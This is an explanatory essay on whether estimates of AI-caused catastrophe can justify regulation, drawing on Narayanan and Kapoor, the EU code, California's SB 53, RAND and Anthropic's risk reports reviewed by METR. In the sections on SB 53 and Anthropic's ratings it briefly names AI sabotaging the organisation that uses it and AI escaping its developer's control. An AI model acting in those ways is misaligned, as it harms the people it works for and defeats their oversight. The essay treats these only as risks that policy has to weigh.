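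The IPCC never settled whether emissions scenarios should be given probabilities. IPCC (2007) summarised both positions without choosing one. In January 2020 two researchers argued in *Nature* that the highest emissions scenario then in common use was very unlikely, and that experts should assign probabilities to all the scenarios. Lawrence and colleagues replied that a single set of probabilities was neither necessary nor reliable, though they agreed that the highest scenario was not among the most likely. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) took on the task of assigning probabilities, which the original team had refused.

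That concession in 2020 matters because even people who reject exact probabilities can usually say that some outcomes are less likely than others, which is sometimes enough for a decision. Lempert and colleagues, who include Nakicenovic from the original dispute, give an example involving climate sensitivity, the warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. An analysis might find that one policy is better than another whenever climate sensitivity is more likely to be above 3.5°C than below it. A government could then choose between the two policies by judging which side of 3.5°C is more likely, without agreeing on a full set of probabilities.

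## Deciding which estimates can justify public policy

A government that restricts what people may do because of a risk estimate owes them reasons to accept that estimate, whereas a company can act on one simply because its directors believe it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can give such reasons for an estimate of the probability of extinction from AI. They do not object to these forecasts as research or as a help to companies making private decisions.

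### The argument from legitimacy

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A government may restrict people's freedom only for reasons that no reasonable person could reject.
2. A probability supplies such a reason only if someone can justify it to a sceptic, using past cases, a reliable theory or the forecaster's proven skill.
3. Nobody can justify a probability of extinction through AI in any of these ways.
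4. So governments should not restrict AI development on the strength of such probabilities.

The opening premise belongs to a tradition in political philosophy associated with John Rawls, who argued that people with different religions and values can share laws only if the laws rest on reasons they could all accept. A Catholic and an atheist can both accept a speed limit based on crash records, but a law based on scripture gives the atheist no reason to obey other than the penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor see an estimated 10% chance of extinction as more like scripture, because someone who doesn't share the forecaster's intuition has nothing to check.

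They add that explanation matters more when a policy imposes large burdens that fall unevenly. Their example is restricting open models, which anyone can download and run. The people and companies who benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative future danger.

Narayanan and Kapoor also put the burden of proof on one side. They list reasons why forecasts might be too high, such as the possibility that worried people are more likely to take up forecasting, but no reasons why they might be too low. They defend this choice in a footnote, arguing that people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions have to justify those estimates and answer the charge of bias. The same duty would apply to anyone who used low estimates to argue for restrictions.

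The argument has two exceptions. Governments may use forecasts of milestones, such as test scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them and because the policies involved, such as preparing for job losses, restrict people less. Governments may also adopt policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible.

### Doubt about low estimates

A commenter on the essay accepted that the forecasts are unreliable and asked why this didn't apply to the essay too. The essay claimed that restrictions on AI development were likely to increase the risk of extinction, but left the argument for a later essay. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know whether a restriction would raise or lower it.

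This is a good objection to that claim, and to treating the lack of a reliable estimate as evidence of safety. It is a weaker objection to the argument from legitimacy, because an official can refuse to act on a figure of 3% without believing that the true figure is close to zero.

The reader also wanted to change the second exception to require that policies be helpful on balance if the risk is high as well. A law that makes companies report serious accidents would be worth having even if AI could never cause a catastrophe, but it would be far too little if the risk were 10%. A government that considers only policies suited to a negligible risk is in practice acting on the lowest estimate.

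### The estimate behind doing nothing

Doing nothing is also a policy. A government that rejects a safety measure because of its cost is acting as though the risk were below the measure's break-even probability.

An American appeals court made a similar point in 2008. The agency that sets fuel standards for light trucks had weighed the costs and benefits of stricter rules, but counted the benefit of lower carbon dioxide emissions as zero because estimates of it varied so widely. The court said that the value might be uncertain but was certainly not zero, and sent the rule back to the agency.

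But that agency had already chosen to compare costs and benefits. A government can also reject a ban because it thinks it has no right to impose one, and that decision implies no estimate. In the liberal tradition that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, a government needs a special justification to restrict people but not to leave them alone.

A better reply is that other people's freedom matters as well as that of AI developers. If a company builds something that might kill its neighbours, the neighbours can also demand a reason that they could not reasonably reject. Many countries already take this view of dangerous products. A drug company has to show regulators trial results before it can sell a new drug, and patients do not have to prove that the drug is harmful. The burden of proof for AI depends on whether AI is more like a new drug or a new book, which is partly a moral question.

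### Unstated probabilities

Defenders of forecasting also argue that officials will use probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. Karger observes that Congress holds hearings on AI as though the risk were large enough to matter, but that participants rarely state the probability they start from. If they did, others could explain why they were more or less worried. He compares this with inflation, where researchers have regularly surveyed professional forecasters since the 1960s.

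A numerical forecast can show a growing danger more clearly than a phrase can, as happened before Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In late January 2022, President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", the phrase that Tetlock criticised as too vague. The combined forecast on Metaculus was 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% on the day of Biden's remark and 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is one favourable example, though, and the forecasters had new reports of troop movements almost every day.

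At a conference that Harvard Kennedy School described in 2026, Tetlock said that prominent forecasters gain little by giving numbers instead of staying vague, since at best they tie with their rivals and at worst they lose status.

But readers can misunderstand numbers too. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a technology optimist because she put the risk of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone an optimist. They use the story to show that officials turn numbers back into vague feelings. It also supports stating numbers, because without the 15% nobody would have noticed how differently Khan was using the word "optimist".

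Karger accepts that an unexplained number from a group of strangers is a poor basis for a decision. Officials find it easier to rely on analysts who can describe how the harm would happen. At the 2026 conference he suggested that researchers start from policymakers' questions instead of the academic literature. This reply is a good reason to publish forecasts and argue about them, which Narayanan and Kapoor also want as long as forecasters explain their methods, but it doesn't show that a government may restrict people because of a forecast.

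### Which premises survive

None of the replies refutes the premise that nobody can justify a specific probability of extinction through AI, because none gives a reason to prefer 3% to 0.38%. But an official doesn't always need a specific probability, because a cheap measure may be worth its cost even if the probability is very low.

The premise about reasonable rejection is too strong. Almost every tax and regulation has reasonable opponents, so a government that followed the premise strictly could do very little. Narayanan and Kapoor's discussion of costs suggests a more workable version, in which a policy needs stronger reasons the more it takes from people and the more unevenly it does so.

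Their rule about the burden of proof is the weakest part. It's fair to expect someone who cites a probability to defend it, but that doesn't mean developers may go ahead until someone does so successfully, because the people exposed to the danger also have a claim.

The median estimate from a survey or forecasting tournament can't justify a costly restriction by itself, but other evidence might, such as tests of what an AI system can do. The first laws on AI risk rely mostly on evidence of that kind.

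### The European code

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes a voluntary code that these companies can sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic have signed it. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories.

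Under the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's code of practice, a company has to model each serious risk and estimate its probability and severity. It may express the estimate as a score such as "moderate", a matrix of words such as "unlikely" and "high", or a matrix of percentages and sums in euros. Its methods have to be state of the art, but Jackson and colleagues point out that the code doesn't define the term and that specialists don't agree on what it covers. One company could therefore submit a detailed simulation and another a few ratings in words, and both could claim to have followed the code.

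The code bases the decision to release a model on tiers, which are measurable levels defined mainly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be above anything the model has reached. The company explains which levels of risk it considers acceptable and why, and leaves a safety margin in case its tests missed some of the model's abilities or users get around its safeguards. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must reduce it before going ahead.

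The code does call for forecasts of milestones. A company has to estimate when its models will pass the highest tier that any of them has reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it has to state its assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of this kind, since everyone will eventually see whether they were right.

The company judges its own risks, but it has to send a report of its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report includes the conditions under which the company's justification would no longer hold. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. The company may redact only what national security law requires. If no outside evaluator took part, it has to explain why.

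These checks need people to carry them out. The chapter recommended that the Commission expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

The code also places the burden of proof on the developer, which must show that a risk is acceptable before it proceeds. Signatories recognise the importance of the precautionary principle where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. This is roughly the reverse of the rule Narayanan and Kapoor propose, although companies sign the code voluntarily.

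### California's law

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster has to be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. It also has to involve one of three things:

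- a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a model carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The law sets no percentage for "foreseeable and material". Its threshold for harm is also much lower, at 50 people, than the one used in the forecasting studies, which is 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people. A risk can therefore be catastrophic under the law but far too small to count in the 2022 tournament.

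Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have to publish how they set thresholds for dangerous abilities. When they release a new model, they also publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how much outsiders were involved. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

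A company doesn't need anyone's approval for these assessments. The main check is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A precise probability would give a court more to examine than the words "very low", so a company's lawyers would have a reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

### Two assessments for governments

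The US Congress has gone further in asking for numbers. A 2022 law ordered the Department of Homeland Security to assess the greatest threats to humanity over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of each threat's likelihood and consequences wherever credible estimates were feasible. RAND did the assessment and published it in 2024 as the Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment.

RAND covered six dangers: asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and AI. For asteroids and supervolcanoes, it could use frequencies based on the geological record. For AI, it described how the technology could make other dangers worse and how much depends on the pace of its development and the quality of its regulation, but it gave no comparable probability of a catastrophe. That is a reasonable way to apply the words "where feasible", and it fairly closely matches Narayanan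 and Kapoor's argument.

The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes the evidence on each danger but recommends no particular policies. It reports that experts disagree widely about how likely people are to lose control of AI, and it gives no probability of its own. More than 100 experts contributed to the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and an advisory panel nominated by some 30 governments and several international bodies commented on it. According to the report, governments face a dilemma because acting early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for better evidence may leave people unprotected.

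### A developer's report and its reviewer

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its *Risk Report*, the first assessment under its current safety policy. The report covers four dangers and summarises each in words.

| Danger | Anthropic's overall rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low |
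| AI helps people make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people make new chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The summary attaches no probabilities to these words and does not use California's definition of "catastrophic". Anthropic applies the term to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and addresses the legal definition in separate documents. A reader who knows only the law could think "very low" describes the risk of any accident that kills 50 people.

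Anthropic separates the risk that its own models add from the risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The distinction matters for policy because a company can truthfully report that it adds little to a danger its competitors already pose, and if every company does this, nobody has accounted for the total risk.

The company also concluded that its work passes a cost-benefit test for society, which is hard to check from risk ratings given in words. Many people would call both a 1 in 1,000 risk and a 1 in a million risk "very low", but for a disaster that would cost $10 trillion, the expected cost is $10 billion at the first risk and $10 million at the second.

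METR (2026) reviewed the part about automated research, with access to some material Anthropic had not published. It agreed that the risk was very low but did not think Anthropic's evidence showed this. Part of that evidence was a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, the framing of its questions and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

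Sample size matters because a small sample can miss a sizeable minority. If 20 people all answer "no" to a question, as many as 14% of the wider group might still answer "yes".

METR's more important criticism was of a structural assumption. Anthropic had argued mainly that its model was far from fully automating research, but AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before then. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of its own later tests, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a major field of research. A rating can therefore be correct even when its published justification is inadequate, but a government that had to defend the rating in public would need an adequate justification.

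In its next report, published in August, Anthropic raised its rating for harm from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had not been running on many chats between May 2025 and April 2026. The February report had listed those filters among the protections behind one of its ratings. The chats may have posed little danger, but no test of the model itself could have revealed that the filters were off.

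The August report also shows how wording can obscure an estimate's closeness to a threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the one Anthropic gave METR. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In METR's version, the central estimate was just under 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

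Both descriptions are accurate, but they could lead to different decisions. Nobody can measure an acceleration in research to within 2%, so an estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the true figure is above or below 2. A company that applied the safety margin described in the European code would treat 1.97 as reaching the limit.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic said in a securities filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models.

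Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. METR writes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is a serious reason. The redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so a different reviewer might have drawn different conclusions. For now the public has to rely on METR's judgment as well as Anthropic's.

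The table compares the five approaches.

| Source of the assessment | Is a number required? | Form of the estimate | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European code | No | Words, scores, ranges or distributions | The AI Office, often with outside evaluators |
| California's SB 53 | No | Published summaries | Nobody in advance, but misleading statements are illegal |
| RAND, under the 2022 law | Where feasible and credible | Frequencies for natural disasters, description for AI | The department reports to Congress |
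| International AI Safety Report | No | Description of evidence and disagreement | A panel nominated by governments and international bodies |
| Anthropic's own policy | No | Ratings such as "very low" | METR, for the part on automated research |

None of the five has produced a probability of AI-caused catastrophe that a government could use to justify a restriction. This avoids false precision, but it leaves the judgments Karger wants people to state mostly unstated.

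### The precedent of climate economics

Governments have based expensive rules on estimates that depend mostly on assumptions. In 2010 the American government began to use official estimates of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. They came from models that combine simple descriptions of the climate and the world economy. Agencies used these estimates to judge whether rules on cars, power stations and appliances were worth their cost.

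In 2013 the economist Robert Pindyck called these models close to useless for analysing policy. He objected first to the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which an analyst reduces the value of future harm. Most of the damage from carbon dioxide lies far in the future, so the rate greatly affects the estimate.

| Discount rate | Value today of $1,000 of damage in 100 years | Official cost of a tonne emitted in 2010 |
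|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $85 | $35 |
| 3% | $52 | $21 |
| 5% | $8 | $5 |

Climate measurements cannot show which discount rate is right, because the choice depends partly on how much people today owe to people not yet born.

Pindyck also argued that modellers had invented the curves that link warming to economic losses. A common curve puts the loss at about 1.5% of the world's output for 2.5°C of warming and 8% for 6°C. Another economist, Martin Weitzman, proposed one that gives almost the same loss at 2.5°C but 50% at 6°C. Nobody has observed an economy after 6°C of warming, so no data can show which curve is right. As with the curves for terrorist attacks, the estimates differ most where the harm would be worst. Pindyck concluded that the models were no help in assessing catastrophic warming, which he considered the main reason to act.

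Several economists who worked with the models replied in 2017. John Weyant argued that the models are mainly useful for comparing policies and showing how the parts of the problem interact, and that people should not judge them by a single output. Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock agreed that the models needed a lot of improvement, but pointed out that agencies still had to put a value on emissions. If an agency uses a published model, its critics can find the assumptions and change them.

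The debate since then has partly supported both sides. Critics of the official figure and politicians both knew exactly which assumptions to change. The first Trump administration counted only damage inside the United States and used higher discount rates, reducing the figure to between $1 and $7. In 2023, under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency used a 2% discount rate and newer research on damage to reach $190. Some of that change came from better evidence, but much of it came from decisions about whose losses to count and how much weight to give the future.

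Pindyck did not think governments should wait for better models. In 2019 he surveyed several hundred experts about the chance of extreme losses and derived a figure of $200 or more a tonne, or $80 to $100 after removing outliers and keeping only the more confident experts. This estimate also depends mostly on assumptions, but he preferred it because it is openly based on opinion, whereas a model can make opinions look like science.

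The precedent supports publishing a figure with its assumptions, but it applies better to some AI policies than to others. A government can make a carbon rule slightly stricter or looser as the figure changes, and almost every figure given above supports some action. A ban on developing advanced AI can't be adjusted so easily, and a mistake in either direction would be much harder to correct.

### Matching the estimate to the policy

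The case for a ban may depend more on whether the ban would work than on the probability of disaster. If the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is right, the expected number of deaths among 8 billion people is about 30 million, and preventing them would justify very large sacrifices. But a ban might not prevent them, because development could move to countries with weaker rules or continue in secret.

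Suppose a ban would either cut the risk by two thirds or, if it backfired, raise it by a third. The ban would reduce the expected risk only if it had more than a one in three chance of working, whether the risk today is 0.38% or 3%. Forecasters have argued for years about the size of the risk and have published far less about how a ban would change it. Supporters of a ban therefore need evidence about its effects, and so do Narayanan and Kapoor when they predict that restrictions would make things worse.

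Narrower restrictions are easier to justify. If tests show that a particular model gives novices real help in making a weapon, a regulator can delay its release without knowing the probability of extinction. Because the company can examine the tests, dispute them and fix the problem, this comes much closer to a reason nobody could reasonably reject.

The table sets out what kind of estimate each use of policy needs.

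| Policy | Estimates that can support it | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Research funding | A wide range of probabilities, or a survey that shows serious disagreement | It restricts nobody directly, and it can replace assumptions with data. The probability still affects how much to spend. |
| Monitoring and incident reports | A credible account of how harm could happen, with forecasts of milestones | The cost is modest and the records are useful even if the risk is negligible. |
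| Ranking safeguards | Comparisons from a risk model such as SaferAI's, if the order holds when the assumptions change | An error that affects every option equally doesn't change the order. |
| Release thresholds | Measured abilities and an upper limit on the risk, with a safety margin and an outside check | The question is whether a model is safe enough, and a best guess close to the threshold can't answer it. |
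| Bans on development | A risk that justifies the cost even on low defensible estimates, and evidence that the ban would reduce it | The costs are large, uneven and hard to reverse. A median from a survey or tournament meets neither condition by itself. |
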